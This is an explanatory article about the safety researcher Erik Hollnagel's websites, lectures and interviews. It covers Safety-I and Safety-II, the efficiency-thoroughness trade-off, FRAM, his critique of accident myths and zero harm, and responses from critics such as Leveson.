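# Erik Hollnagel's online essays and public lectures on safety

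## Erik Hollnagel, his websites and his talks

Erik Hollnagel (born 1941) is a Danish psychologist and safety researcher. He helped to found resilience engineering, the study of how organisations keep working under expected and unexpected conditions, and how to improve that ability. Outside the field he is best known for his terms Safety-I and Safety-II. Safety-I is the view that a system is safe when as little as possible goes wrong, while Safety-II, his alternative, is the view that a system is safe when as much as possible goes well under varying conditions. He has written books about these ideas, and for some twenty years he has also presented them in short web essays and in talks to practitioners such as pilots, hospital staff, pipeline contractors and control-room engineers.

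Hollnagel has had a large influence on health care. Sujan and colleagues (2026) trace that history in *Resilience engineering concepts, Safety-II language, FRAM practice, and co-creating communities*, and credit him with giving patient safety an alternative to its older models of error and compliance. They call the contrast between Safety-I and Safety-II contested, but they think it helped practitioners and policymakers see safety differently.

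### From programmer to professor of patient safety

Hollnagel began his career as a programmer in Copenhagen, where he worked from 1962 to 1968, according to the CV that accompanies his interview on the PreAccident Investigation Podcast (2018). He took a master's degree in psychology at Copenhagen and a doctorate at Aarhus, where he taught from 1971. In 1978 he moved to Risø, the Danish national laboratory, and from 1982 to 1985 he led research on man-machine interaction at the Halden Reactor Project, an OECD nuclear research programme in Norway.

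During the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, the operators were confused about what was happening inside the reactor. The safety theories of the day could not explain why. In 1983 Hollnagel and David Woods published the paper that introduced the term "cognitive systems engineering". They wanted researchers to study people and machines as one unit that controls a process, a joint cognitive system, instead of as two parts that exchange signals.

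He then worked as a consultant in Denmark and England and spent a second period at Halden, before taking a chair in human-machine interaction at Linköping in Sweden in 1999. He held the industrial safety chair at the École des Mines in Paris from 2006 to 2011. He then returned to Denmark as chief consultant to a regional centre for quality improvement in health care and professor at the University of Southern Denmark. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Erik Hollnagel, PhD* (2019), an interview for the US government's patient-safety site, he told the physician Robert Wachter that his turn to medicine began when staff at the university hospital approached him, wanting better training in risk and safety. He was a professor of computer science in Sweden at the time.

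Hollnagel is now emeritus at Linköping, Paris and Southern Denmark. The author biography for his *From Safety to Safely* (2026) also lists him as scientific director at the Institute of Resilient Systems+ in Seoul. *Erik Hollnagel*, a profile in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, credits him with more than 500 publications and 28 books, and describes him as "still struggling to make sense of the blooming, buzzing confusion".

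### The two websites

Hollnagel's main site, erikhollnagel.com, has short essays under the heading "ideas", pages about his books, and year-by-year lists of his publications and keynotes. It also has some longer papers, such as *A Tale of Two Safeties* (2012), a free working paper about how organisations that attend only to failures become habituated to what goes right and stop noticing it.

Hollnagel was publishing short pieces online well before he used the terms Safety-I and Safety-II. In January 2006 the blogger Jack Vinson found a set of topic overviews on Hollnagel's "Research Topics" page at Linköping and quoted a passage from one of them in *Failures and ETTO* (Vinson, 2006). The passage already contains most of the argument that Hollnagel later presented to audiences in other industries.

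Less can be established about safetysynthesis.com. Hollnagel's slides for talks in 2015 and 2017 give only a Gmail address. From 2020 on, he also uses an address at safetysynthesis.com. This is good evidence that the domain is his, but it doesn't show what he has published there.

### A guide to the talks and interviews

Most of the talks survive as slides, which preserve his claims and diagrams without the spoken reasoning that joined them. The 2008 lecture is an exception, because its host wrote a report of it, and the 2019 interview is a full transcript. The main public appearances, with their audiences, are these:

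- **17 December 2008.** A lecture for Namahn, a Brussels design consultancy, which summarised it in Namahn's *To err is human* (2008).
- **2009.** Fifteen conference keynotes in a single year, which Hollnagel (2016) lists on his own site. He spoke to the Swedish rail administration in Örebro, nuclear inspectors and industry in Wigan, a maritime safety conference in Haugesund, air-traffic researchers in Munich and a patient-safety seminar in Paris, among others.
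- **November 2013.** Hollnagel's *The ETTO Principle* (2013), slides for aviation readers on SKYbrary. A second set from that year, Hollnagel's *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2013), borrows Mr Micawber's remark in *David Copperfield* that accidents "will occur in the best-regulated families".
- **2015.** Hollnagel's *Some myths about industrial safety* (2015), slides on beliefs about safety that he considers mistaken, on the site of an association of pipeline contractors.
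- **2017.** Hollnagel's *Health Care* (2017), a keynote on safety and resilience for health-care staff in New Zealand.
- **31 March 2018.** The PreAccident Investigation Podcast, for people who investigate accidents and manage safety at work. Safety on Tap, another podcast for safety practitioners, has an undated interview about Safety-II in practice.
- **June 2019.** The PSNet interview with Wachter, for clinicians and hospital managers.
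- **2020.** Hollnagel's *How to Measure and Manage Systemic Potentials* (2020), slides on the website of the US Federal Aviation Administration, about an organisation's capacity to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate.
- **1 February 2021.** Hollnagel's *Is Safety Really Enough?* (2021), for the British airline pilots' association. The date comes from a fellow speaker at the online conference, Shorrock (2021), in *Setting the Scene*.
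- **2021.** Hollnagel's *Managing Healthcare Safely* (2021), slides for a health-care audience on learning from work that goes well.
- **2023.** Hollnagel's *Human factors in control* (2023), on people and automation, for a Norwegian forum of control-room and human-factors specialists. He probably spoke at its April meeting in Ålesund: the participants that SINTEF (2023), the research institute behind the forum, listed for that month include the Institute of Resilient Systems+ alongside Equinor, Kongsberg Maritime and the petroleum regulator.
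- **12 June 2026.** A half-hour keynote at Lund University, for graduates of its master's programme in human factors and system safety. Woltjer and Bergström (2026), in *20-Year Jubilee of the MSc Programme in Human Factors and System Safety*, list it without a title and print no text of it. The panel scheduled straight after it had the title "From theory to practice: mission impossible?"

The audiences have little in common, which matters partly because Hollnagel thinks all industries misjudge one another. He told Wachter that people in each industry see their own problems but "only all the nice things" elsewhere, so they believe that somebody else has the solutions. People in health care like to compare it with aviation, but he thinks air traffic management is a closer match and that they have hardly looked at it.

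### The basic concepts

In the PSNet interview, Hollnagel described nurses in some Australian hospitals who had computers and equipment on trolleys and were told to take the trolley everywhere. They could not take it into the rooms of patients in sterile conditions, so they found workarounds. Hollnagel said that insisting on the trolley would not have helped, because in some cases the nurses knew they could not bring it in, and sometimes the regulations contradicted each other.

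*Work-as-imagined* is work as designers, managers and regulators believe it is or should be done, which here means taking the trolley to the bedside. *Work-as-done* is work as people actually do it, with the trolley left in the corridor. Hollnagel told Wachter that everybody knows how their own work goes but has to imagine the work of others, whether those people are above or below them in the hierarchy.

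When a nurse leaves the trolley at the door, memorises a dose from the screen and goes in, that is an example of *performance variability*, the adjustments people make to fit their work to the time, information and resources they have. The nurse's adjustment has a purpose, and without some such adjustment the patient would get no medicine. The word "variability" can mislead because it usually suggests noise or carelessness.

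The nurse must also choose between walking back to the screen to confirm the figure, which takes time that the next patient may need, and trusting memory, which is quicker. Hollnagel calls this the *efficiency-thoroughness trade-off* (ETTO), the choice between spending time and effort on preparing a task and spending them on doing it. In his slides for SKYbrary, Hollnagel (2013) writes that people and organisations make this trade-off "practically always". They lean towards efficiency when output has priority and towards thoroughness when safety or quality does. Nobody can maximise both, and an activity with too little of either will fail.

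If the dose is right, both of his definitions of safety count the episode as a success. Someone who follows *Safety-I* has nothing to look into, because nothing went wrong, while someone who follows *Safety-II* wants to know how the nurses manage without the trolley every day and what would make it easier for them. *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper by Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), is the fullest free statement of the two views. It explains that Safety-I treats people mainly as a hazard because they are the most variable part of the system, whereas Safety-II treats them as a resource because of that same flexibility.

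### How the concepts connect

The 2008 lecture is the earliest of these talks for which a full account survives. In it, Hollnagel arrived at ETTO by criticising accident investigation. He argued that investigators look for what went wrong and try to eliminate error. This approach dates back to the Industrial Revolution and may work for machines, but not for people, whose performance varies even in tasks they repeat every day. He also thought that investigators tend to "create" the causes they believe they find, and that fashions in causes change with society. For about three decades after 1945, investigators blamed most accidents on technical failure. The emphasis began to move to human failure after Three Mile Island, and to organisations after the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986. He classed the 2008 financial crisis, then under way, as organisational and expected future accidents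 to inspire new kinds of cause.

Hollnagel wanted to explain why things go right most of the time, and his answer was ETTO. People trade thoroughness for speed to get something done, not for any bad reason. Namahn's report includes his comparison with birds, which could eat less in safety but risk feeding in the open, where food is plentiful and danger is greatest.

The birds are memorable but they blur the idea a little. A bird weighs food against danger, while the definition on the 2013 slides concerns the narrower trade-off between preparation and execution, and a person can prepare carefully for reasons unrelated to safety. Hollnagel complicated the trade-off further in 2019, when he told Wachter that people who want to be efficient later have to be thorough now. So thoroughness can serve efficiency over a longer period, even though the two compete at any given moment.

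The full argument is easiest to follow on the 2021 health-care slides. Working conditions never completely match what anyone has imagined or specified, so people adjust what they do, individually and in groups, to the demands, conflicts and interruptions they meet. These adjustments are approximate because time, staff and information are always limited. They are usually good enough, but occasionally they are not, and the outcome is bad. Failure therefore needs no separate mechanism. A nurse who remembers the dose correctly on a hundred shifts has done the same thing as a nurse who, after an interruption, uses another patient's figure.

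Hollnagel disagrees most sharply with Safety-I about what causes accidents. In the white paper, he and his co-authors attribute to Safety-I a "bimodal" view of work, in which good outcomes occur when a system functions and bad ones when it malfunctions. On that view, a manager can find the malfunction and remove it. But there may be no malfunction to find if Hollnagel is right that accidents come from unforeseen combinations of the trade-offs that normally succeed, as he said in the 2008 lecture.

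He had drawn a finer distinction in the essay that Vinson quoted in 2006, where he wrote that the adaptability of human work is the *reason* for failures, "although it is never the cause of the failures". He attributed the failures to variability in context and conditions. He objected above all to the demand that people be thorough "when with hindsight it was wrong to be efficient". This is persuasive as a warning against blame, because the nurse had no way of knowing which shift would be the bad one. The word "never" is harder to defend, because if a second look at the screen would have caught the wrong figure, most people would call the missing look one cause of the error, and could do so without blaming anybody.

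The practical conclusion has a similar gap. On the 2013 slides, Hollnagel warns that constraining variability in order to remove failures "will also remove successful everyday work". That follows for a blanket ban on workarounds, which would leave the patients in sterile rooms without care, but not for every constraint. A hospital could install a second screen inside the room and forbid nurses to rely on memory for doses, and it might lose very little successful work. Whether a rule removes more failure than success depends on the rule and the ward, so someone has to check its effects there. The white paper is more moderate than the slides. It accepts that a Safety-I approach still works for many adverse events and recommends combining the two views.

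## The 2015 lecture against five beliefs about accidents

In his 2015 slides for pipeline contractors, Hollnagel turned his account of everyday work against five beliefs that he thinks safety programmes take for granted:

1. All accidents have causes, which people can find and fix.
2. Different types of bad outcome occur in characteristic ratios.
3. Human error is the major cause of accidents.
4. Accident investigation is a rational search for root causes.
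5. Systems will be safe if people comply with procedures.

Hollnagel calls these beliefs myths, which he defines as convenient but false ideas that people accept without question. He therefore has to show both that each belief is false and that people who work in safety hold it. Critics have disputed both claims.

### The causality credo

The first belief rests on what Hollnagel calls the *causality credo*. It has three steps, which Hollnagel (2016), in *Resilience Engineering*, spells out in prose:

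1. Accidents happen because something has gone wrong. Bad outcomes have bad causes, just as good outcomes have good ones.
2. Anyone who collects enough evidence can find those causes, and can then eliminate them or make them harmless.
3. Since every accident has causes that someone can find, it is possible to prevent all accidents.

Many companies turn the third step into a goal of *zero harm*, meaning no accidents or injuries at all.

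Hollnagel links the credo to three biases. People expect big events to have big causes and bad results to come from bad actions, and when something ambiguous happens, they assume somebody meant it. His own theory contradicts the second, since he thinks accidents come from the same adjustments that make work succeed on other days.

The last step of the credo is weak even for someone who accepts the first two. An investigator can find every cause of last year's accident without being able to foresee next year's, and finding some causes, such as bad weather, does not remove them. Someone can also want zero deaths without holding the credo, so refuting the credo would not by itself refute zero harm. For example, a barrier along the middle of a road prevents head-on collisions whether a driver fell asleep, skidded or looked at a phone, so the road authority doesn't have to find out which.

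### Causes that do not last

Hollnagel's main reply to the credo is that the causes of an accident often no longer exist when it is investigated. One of his slides shows the conditions behind a car crash: the driver is tired and on medication, it is dark and raining, and the car has worn tyres, poor maintenance and no anti-lock brakes. An investigator who follows the credo treats these conditions as stable and works backwards from the wreck to find them. Hollnagel answers that the wreck remains, but the investigator can only infer the pattern of causes that existed "at one point in time".

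Inferring a cause from its effect is easy to get wrong. In *Understanding How Something Happens*, Hollnagel (2017) compares this inference with a fallacy: if A then B; B has happened; therefore A. For example, a skid does not prove that the tyres were worn, even though worn tyres cause skids.

In this case, though, the investigator can measure the tread, because the tyres were bad for months before the accident and are still bad afterwards. Fatigue and rain are gone by the next morning, but even they leave traces in shift rosters and weather records.

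Some accidents consist mostly of lasting conditions. In *Observations on Zero Harm, and the Management of Health & Safety*, the accident-investigation firm Neucom (2020) describes a death in October 2014 at a factory owned by the construction group Laing O'Rourke, where free-standing concrete panels toppled onto a worker. The court heard that the factory had more panels than it could cope with. People on the shop floor had already raised concerns, and the government's safety inspector said the companies could easily have prevented the death by acting on earlier warnings. The surplus of panels was a lasting condition rather than a fleeting coincidence, and someone could have found and fixed it, although hindsight can make warnings look clearer than they were at the time.

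For accidents that do come from passing combinations, Hollnagel developed the *functional resonance analysis method* (FRAM). The analyst starts with how the activity works when it goes right and lists its functions, the things people and machines have to do, rather than the system's parts. For each function, the analyst notes what starts it, what it produces, and which preconditions, resources, time limits and controls it depends on. One function's output often serves as another's input or resource, and these links make up the model. The analyst then examines how each function normally varies and what happens further along when several vary at once.

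On a hospital ward, the functions might include reading a dose on a screen, carrying it in memory to the bedside, answering colleagues' questions and giving the drug. All of them vary a little every day without harm. One day a question interrupts the nurse, who is carrying a dose in memory. The nurse goes back to check, but a colleague has opened another patient's record, and the nurse reads the wrong dose. Nothing has malfunctioned, but ordinary variations have reinforced one another, which Hollnagel calls "resonance". An analyst using FRAM still explains the error by what led to it, without looking for a broken part, because the patient would have had the right dose if the nurse had not been interrupted. Hollnagel lists accident analysis and risk analysis, the standard tasks of Safety-I, among FRAM's uses.

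### What investigators look for

Hollnagel disputes the idea that investigators search rationally for root causes. He says they face public pressure and deadlines after serious accidents, have a narrow range of methods, and look for liability as well as causes. He also cites Nietzsche's view that people find the unknown so distressing that they prefer any explanation to none. People may therefore accept an explanation because it makes them feel safe, even if it doesn't make them safer.

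In root cause analysis, an investigator asks why something happened, then asks why again of each answer. Hollnagel asks when the investigator should stop. One might stop at the nurse's lapse of memory and another at the staffing budget. He concludes that people construct causes by tacit social agreement, and that there is no "root" cause to detect. The stopping point is a convention, but that doesn't mean the investigators made up the links leading to it. The lapse of memory and the budget can both be real, whichever one the report names as the root.

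He sums up his view as "what you look for is what you find". *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) applies this idea to eight accident investigation manuals. It examines their assumptions about how accidents happen, the factors investigators are supposed to consider, and how an investigation is organised from beginning to end. All eight manuals used what the paper calls complex linear models, in which an accident results from a combination of failures and hidden weaknesses, as in the picture of holes lining up in slices of Swiss cheese. The manuals generally covered people, technology, organisation and information. The causes an investigation identified typically became specific problems to fix.

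The study is good evidence that the manuals share one model of accidents. It is weaker evidence that the model determines what investigators find, because the study compares manuals, not investigations. A direct test would be to give the same accident to several teams with different manuals and see whether their findings differed. The eight manuals might also agree because the model is useful.

### The accident pyramid

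The belief in fixed ratios comes from a famous diagram, a pyramid that safety managers draw from Frank Bird's numbers. In 1974 Bird published an analysis of 1,753,498 reported accidents in 21 industrial groups. For every major injury, he found 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 near misses. He concluded that it was foolish to put all the effort into the few events at the top of the pyramid when 630 others offered a larger basis for control.

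Hollnagel replies that the ratio depends on what people choose to count. One railway definition on his slides includes anything that delays the day's first Shinkansen, the Japanese high-speed train, by more than ten minutes. Another, which sets its threshold in rupees, leaves out trespassers and passengers killed through their own carelessness. He then makes a pyramid of Denmark's animal numbers in 2012, with one or two wolves at the top, followed by five bison, 100,000 horses and 28 million pigs, though nobody would expect to get rid of the wolves by keeping fewer pigs.

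The joke is a good argument against treating a ratio as proof that small and large accidents have a common origin, but sometimes they do have one. A pig can't turn into a wolf, but a spanner that falls from a scaffold and hits nobody could have killed a person standing a metre to the left. Hollnagel's theory is surprisingly close to the pyramid. He reads the first version, from 1929, as implying that injuries and no-injury events happen in the same way, so people should study the no-injury events. His theory extends this reasoning to failures and successes, which he thinks also happen in the same way, and he concludes that people should study the successes.

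### "Human error" and how often people deviate

Hollnagel quotes a traffic-safety foundation's figure that human error is involved in 90.3% of road crashes. He then supposes that 1 event in 10,000 goes wrong and that people are responsible in 80–90% of those cases, and asks whether they are also responsible for 80–90% of the 9,999 events that go right. If they are, finding a person's action behind an accident explains very little, because people's actions are behind most of the successes too.

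He also thinks "error" is a label people attach afterwards. People choose actions to fit the situation, and an action counts as correct if it produces the expected result. If it doesn't, an investigator calls it an error and, with hindsight, identifies the alternative that would have been right.

Some invented numbers make his question easier to test. Suppose that workers carry out 1,000,000 tasks and have 100 accidents, and that 90 of the accidents involve a deviation from procedure. The investigator's report will say that 90% of accidents involve a deviation. What this means depends on how often workers deviate when nothing goes wrong:

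| Tasks with a deviation | Accident risk with a deviation | Accident risk without one | Effect of deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | 90 in 900,000 (1 in 10,000) | 10 in 100,000 (1 in 10,000) | None |
| 100,000 | 90 in 100,000 (9 in 10,000) | 10 in 900,000 (1 in 90,000) | 81 times the risk |
| 990,000 | 90 in 990,000 (1 in 11,000) | 10 in 10,000 (1 in 1,000) | One eleventh of the risk |

The 90% figure is the same in all three cases, so Hollnagel is right that it proves little on its own. But he can't conclude from this that error is unimportant. If workers deviate in only 100,000 tasks, accidents are much more likely in tasks with deviations, and nobody can rule that out without observing ordinary work. Even then, workers may deviate mostly when equipment is broken or staff are short. Those tasks were already more dangerous, so part of the 81-fold difference would come from the conditions.

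On the fifth belief, about compliance, Hollnagel argues that real working situations always differ from what a procedure assumes, so strict compliance can harm both safety and efficiency. Managers who discover the mismatch are tempted to change the work, because only the procedure is clear. He thinks changing the procedure is harder, partly because it threatens those in charge. He recommends getting better information about the work, and faster. If nearly everybody deviates from a procedure and the few who comply have more accidents, the procedure is probably bad. His advice is sensible for a procedure written for equipment that the site no longer has. But deviations from a rule that a pipeline crew must test the air before entering a confined space seem more likely to be rare and dangerous.

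### Zero harm

Opponents of zero harm tend not to separate three claims that each need their own evidence. They say that zero is unattainable, that the goal makes people hide accidents, and that it draws attention away from the worst risks.

Defenders answer the first claim by denying that zero is a target. In *Vision Zero*, Zwetsloot, Leka and Kines (2017) define their approach as the assumption that all accidents, harm and diseases are preventable, but they call implementing it a process. Zwetsloot and Kines describe it as a journey towards an ideal, which an organisation can begin whatever its current safety record. They also list the principles behind the German accident insurers' version, one of which is that people make mistakes, so at least that version does not depend on perfect workers.

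Two British construction researchers, Fred Sherratt and Andrew Dainty, find this evasive. In *Responses to the Vision Zero Articles*, they ask why zero should not be the target if all accidents are preventable, and why the number is in the name if people are not supposed to aim at it. They have a point about the name, since a worker who sees "zero" on a site poster will probably read it as a number.

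The claim about reporting is easy to believe. If a cut finger would end a run of 300 accident-free days, and perhaps cost the whole team a bonus, the injured worker has a reason to bandage it and say nothing. Sherratt and Dainty want companies to be cautious until it is clear that zero programmes do not damage reporting and learning, but they supply no evidence themselves in this reply. A bonus for having fewer than five accidents would also tempt people to keep quiet, so some of the underreporting may be due to the bonus rather than the target of zero.

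Laing O'Rourke acted on the third claim in 2015, when it introduced a policy that concentrates on preventing deaths. *Is it time to embrace ‘Safety Differently’?*, an article in the trade magazine Construction Management, described this way of thinking as a hard sell because it asks the industry to give up zero harm and accept accidents more readily as part of working life. According to the magazine, the construction union UCATT objected that "small injuries are not small concerns for workers", who can lose a significant amount of pay. The company may be right that money spent on preventing cut fingers does nothing to stop a crane from collapsing, but the union's members still suffer the smaller injuries.

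There is little evidence on whether zero programmes work. Zwetsloot and Kines report a study of 27 companies in seven European countries, based on workshops and a survey of managers and workers. Commitment was high in all the companies, and the researchers considered it the main driver of long-term improvement. But every company had adopted the zero vision, so the study could not compare them with similar companies that had not. Defenders also point to an aluminium smelter in New Zealand that cut its injuries under a zero goal. Sherratt and Dainty reply that the smelter succeeded by persisting with the "hierarchy of control", the standard rule that a company should remove a hazard if it can before relying on procedures or protective equipment.

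In *UK construction safety* (2017), Sherratt and Dainty compared large British construction companies that had signed up to some form of zero with those that had not. According to Neucom, they checked the websites of 20 of the largest and found that nine had signed up and eleven had not. Between 2011–12 and 2014–15, the nine zero companies had 4 deaths and 214 major injuries, while the other eleven had no deaths and 135 major injuries. Sherratt and Dainty found 7 deaths or major injuries per billion pounds of turnover at the zero companies and 6 at the others. They concluded that a worker was "marginally more likely" to have a serious accident on a large site with a zero programme.

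This difference is small, and because both rates are rounded, the real gap could be anything from almost nothing to nearly 2. All four deaths were at zero companies, but the rates imply that these companies had a little under 60% of the turnover. If deaths simply followed turnover, all four would fall among them about one time in nine. Turnover is also a rough measure of danger, because a company that digs tunnels can earn the same as one that fits out offices. If zero programmes do discourage reporting, though, the true injury rate at those companies was higher than the figures show.

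Neucom, which supports a suitably defined zero goal, objects mainly to the use of websites. It cites a safety director at one contractor who called his company's version of zero harm "window dressing for clients". It also believes that three of the four deaths were at Laing O'Rourke, though this is an inference because Sherratt and Dainty did not name the companies. Laing O'Rourke's board had signed up to a zero programme at the time, but Neucom doubts that the sites ever practised it and would move the three deaths to the other group. Correcting the data this way is risky, because if poor safety on a site counts as proof that the company never really adopted zero harm, no death can ever count against zero harm.

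So the comparison is no evidence that zero programmes save lives, and only weak evidence that they cause deaths. Sherratt and Dainty themselves urged caution about their findings.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor with 40 years in safety engineering, thinks Hollnagel is attacking a view that engineers do not hold. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) asks who believes the first myth in his 2014 book, which is worded much as it is in the lecture. She writes that most people think accidents have causes, but not that anyone can always find them, and gives the example of Malaysia Airlines flight MH370. She can't think of any engineer who believes all causes can be eliminated. Engineers commonly talk about "unknown unknowns", and they would have no reason to carry out a risk assessment if they thought they had foreseen everything.

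Leveson also accuses Hollnagel of confusing workplace safety with the safety of engineered systems such as aircraft. American aerospace and defence engineers have practised what they call System Safety since the 1950s. She agrees that resilience and flexibility matter, but thinks engineers have to build them into the whole system, whereas Safety-II focuses almost entirely on the people operating it. She calls Safety-II "a giant step backward", especially where organisations fund it by cutting back on methods that work better.

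Her distinction between the two fields settles part of the dispute. In workplace safety, people do say that all accidents are preventable. Zwetsloot and colleagues include this in their definition, and Zwetsloot and Kines count more than 11,000 organisations in an international campaign based on it, at least for serious accidents. OSHwiki, the online encyclopedia of the EU's workplace-safety agency, recommends looking for the root causes of near misses and says that, under the zero vision, bad luck is not an acceptable explanation. So Hollnagel did not invent the credo. Leveson has the better case about engineers, because neither the 2015 slides nor the 2016 article names one who thinks that every accident is preventable. The eight manuals don't settle the matter, since a manual can instruct investigators to find and fix failures without implying that accidents will stop.

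Her own work has been similarly simplified. A text published by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) lists her accident model, STAMP, with the domino and Swiss cheese models, and describes such models as usually linear. STAMP explains accidents through control and feedback across a whole system, so the description fits it badly.

Leveson is also puzzled that Hollnagel spends 200 pages attacking established practices and then recommends keeping them. Hollnagel had already proposed combining the two views in the white paper and the 2016 article, but this does not answer her complaint that he misdescribes the methods he wants to keep.

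## Talks and an essay on measuring safety by what goes well

Most safety managers count accidents and injuries, so anyone who tells them to study successes has to explain what to measure. Hollnagel addressed this question in two keynotes for health-care staff in New Zealand in 2017.

### Counting failures and counting successes

Hollnagel's starting point is that people want safety to increase but usually measure it with a number they want to fall. A hospital that counts accidents is counting the times when safety was absent. If 1 event in 10,000 goes wrong, the hospital studies that one and ignores the 9,999 that went well. On his 2021 health-care slides, Hollnagel compares this to studying happy marriages by looking only at divorces, an analogy he credits to the Dutch patient-safety researcher Marit de Vos.

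His main example in New Zealand is blood samples labelled with the wrong patient's name, about 1 in 2,000. He shows a list of causes from an Australian source, including labelling tubes away from the bedside, failing to check the patient's identity, similar names and pre-printed labels. The source gives 40 recommendations: 12 on equipment, 9 on staff, 8 on culture, 6 on procedures, 3 on the environment and 2 on patients. A hospital could carry out all 40 without learning how its staff get the other 1,999 samples right.

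Hollnagel describes the problem as a fraction with a missing denominator. Hospitals know roughly how many accidents they have, but usually not how many times the same work went well. The blood samples don't fit this description well, because the figure of 1 in 2,000 requires some estimate of how many samples staff take. But the hospital doesn't know how people handle the correct ones. As with deviations from procedure, nobody can tell how much labelling away from the bedside matters without knowing how often staff do it when nothing goes wrong, which is the keynote's best argument for studying work that goes well.

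In the other keynote, Hollnagel (2017) proposes a new measure of safety, the number of acceptable outcomes, and writes that the more there are, the safer the system is. The traditional approach counts accidents. Another approach counts the accidents that people prevented, following the organisational theorist Karl Weick's description of reliability as a "dynamic non-event". Hollnagel objects that nobody can observe or measure a non-event.

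Taken literally, this measure doesn't work. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 samples and mislabels 5, and the next year takes 20,000 and mislabels 10. Its acceptable outcomes have risen from 9,995 to 19,990, so by this measure it is twice as safe, but twice as many patients have had their blood mixed up. Dividing by the number of samples solves that problem, but the resulting success rate is one minus the failure rate, so it adds no new information. It also makes changes harder to notice. If failures double from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the success rate falls only from 99.99% to 99.98%.

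So counting successes adds little to counting failures, although watching how people succeed may add a lot. Hollnagel comes close to saying this when he writes that people must understand how everyday clinical work goes right before they can define meaningful measurements. He also advises them to choose what to study by how often it happens, not by how severe it is. That is reasonable for blood tubes, but it would be bad advice about fires, because wards need to practise for them even though most never have one.

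### The 2021 talk to airline pilots

In *Is Safety Really Enough?*, his 2021 talk to British airline pilots, Hollnagel moves from measuring safety to managing the whole organisation. He quotes an American standard that defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. A risk counts as acceptable once it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that reducing it further would cost far more than it was worth. Hollnagel thinks this definition tells people only what to get away from. He writes that people can avoid something by going in any direction but can reach something only by going in the right one. This is true only if there is a single thing to avoid, since a pilot turning away from a thunderstorm may also have to avoid a mountain.

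Hollnagel would rather managers aim for performance as required, which he considers the common basis of safety, productivity, quality and trust. He doubts that anyone can manage these separately. For example, an airline that shortens the time between flights to improve punctuality also leaves its crews less time for checks, and different departments may be responsible for punctuality and checks. He warns that managers planning a change tend to assume that everything will go to plan, conditions will stay stable and nothing else will happen meanwhile.

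His case for putting performance first depends partly on a claim about accidents. Making sure that things go well also reduces accidents, he writes, "But not the other way around!" Some invented numbers show when this is true. An organisation carries out 10,000 tasks, of which 10 fail, and its managers then make one of three changes:

| | Tasks | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10,000 | 10 | 9,990 |
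| Prevent half the failures | 10,000 | 5 | 9,995 |
| Do half the work | 5,000 | 5 | 4,995 |
| Do twice the work | 20,000 | 20 | 19,980 |

If the number of tasks stays at 10,000, the claim is wrong, because every failure that managers prevent becomes a success. Hollnagel's asymmetry appears only when managers halve the failures by halving the work, as an airline might by cancelling every flight in doubtful weather. Doubling the work is a problem for the other half of his claim, because successes and failures both double. His claim therefore requires the number of tasks to stay fixed when things go better and to fall when managers prevent accidents.

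A more charitable reading is that some tasks neither fail nor go well. A flight that diverts to another airport has not crashed, but it hasn't taken its passengers to their destination either. A rule that turned crashes into diversions would reduce accidents without adding successes, but only because it would stop some useful work. Many safety measures don't do that. A cockpit alarm that warns of high ground, for example, prevents crashes while the airline flies the same routes as before.

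The talk identifies a weakness in accident counts. A hospital that cancels half its operations will report fewer surgical accidents, but that figure will not include the patients who get worse on the waiting list.

### The essay on resilience engineering

Hollnagel develops the idea of performance as required in "Resilience Engineering", an undated essay from his website. The word "resilience", Hollnagel explains, first described timber that could take a sudden load without breaking. Ecologists, psychologists and business writers later borrowed it. His own field has changed its definition at least twice:

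- **2006:** an organisation's ability to maintain or regain a stable state, so that it can carry on after a major mishap or under continuous stress.
- **2010:** a system's ability to adjust before, during or after changes and disturbances, so that it can sustain required operations under expected and unexpected conditions.
- **Later:** the same ability, extended to opportunities as well as changes and disturbances.

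Under the 2006 definition, a hospital shows resilience only when something threatens it. The 2010 definition also covers ordinary days, and the latest would include filling an operating slot that a patient has cancelled at short notice. Degerman and Wiig (2025) describe a similar change between 2004 and 2024, from sustaining a system's function around an adverse event to performing under varying conditions. They add that views of what resilience is and how to foster it have become more varied across disciplines.

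Hollnagel thinks resilient performance requires four abilities, which he also calls potentials: to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate. *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues, 2022) illustrates them with a hospital during the COVID-19 pandemic. The hospital monitors how many infected patients it has admitted and how many staff are off sick. It responds by changing shifts and moving non-urgent services into the community. It learns by working out what helped in earlier waves, and anticipates by predicting how rising infections will affect its capacity.

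The essay ranks organisations by how many of these abilities they have:

1. A system of the first kind monitors and responds. It may survive for a while if it can finish each response before it needs the next, but Hollnagel does not consider it really resilient.
2. A system of the second kind also learns, and uses what it learns to change what it looks for and what it does.
3. A system of the third kind also anticipates. This involves a gamble, because acting early wastes effort if the prediction is wrong, while waiting may make a larger response necessary.
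4. A system of the fourth kind includes itself in its predictions. A hospital of this kind would expect that if it opened more beds, its neighbours might send it more patients.

The ranking has no place for an organisation that forecasts well but learns badly, though one is easy to imagine. The abilities are more useful as a list of questions, and Hollnagel presented them that way in New Zealand as the Resilience Assessment Grid. Managers ask which events they have a response ready for, what triggers it, how long they take to interpret their measurements, whether they learn from successes as well as failures, and how far ahead they look. The answers can show managers what to change, which a total of successes does not. For example, a department with no agreed threshold for calling in extra staff can set one. But the answers describe preparation, and a department with excellent plans can still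 respond badly, so somebody has to compare the answers with what happens to patients.

Towards the end of his historical account, Hollnagel calls for resilience engineering to separate itself from safety. He wants the field to study how systems perform, including how they use opportunities, and he describes even Safety-II as "just another step on the road ahead". This separation has a drawback that the essay doesn't discuss. A hospital that gets through a busy winter by sending patients home early will have sustained its required operations, but finding out whether those patients came to harm at home still means counting bad outcomes.

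### Advice for everyday work

Hollnagel's most practical advice is in the 2019 PSNet interview, where Wachter asked how hospital managers could get better at seeing how people work. Hollnagel said it was "not as simple as" sending an executive to the ward every fortnight. He said people at all levels have to notice what they take for granted and check it with one another, so he recommended helping staff talk about their work in general, not only about what had gone wrong. For the nurses and their trolleys, managers would study the workarounds before changing the system.

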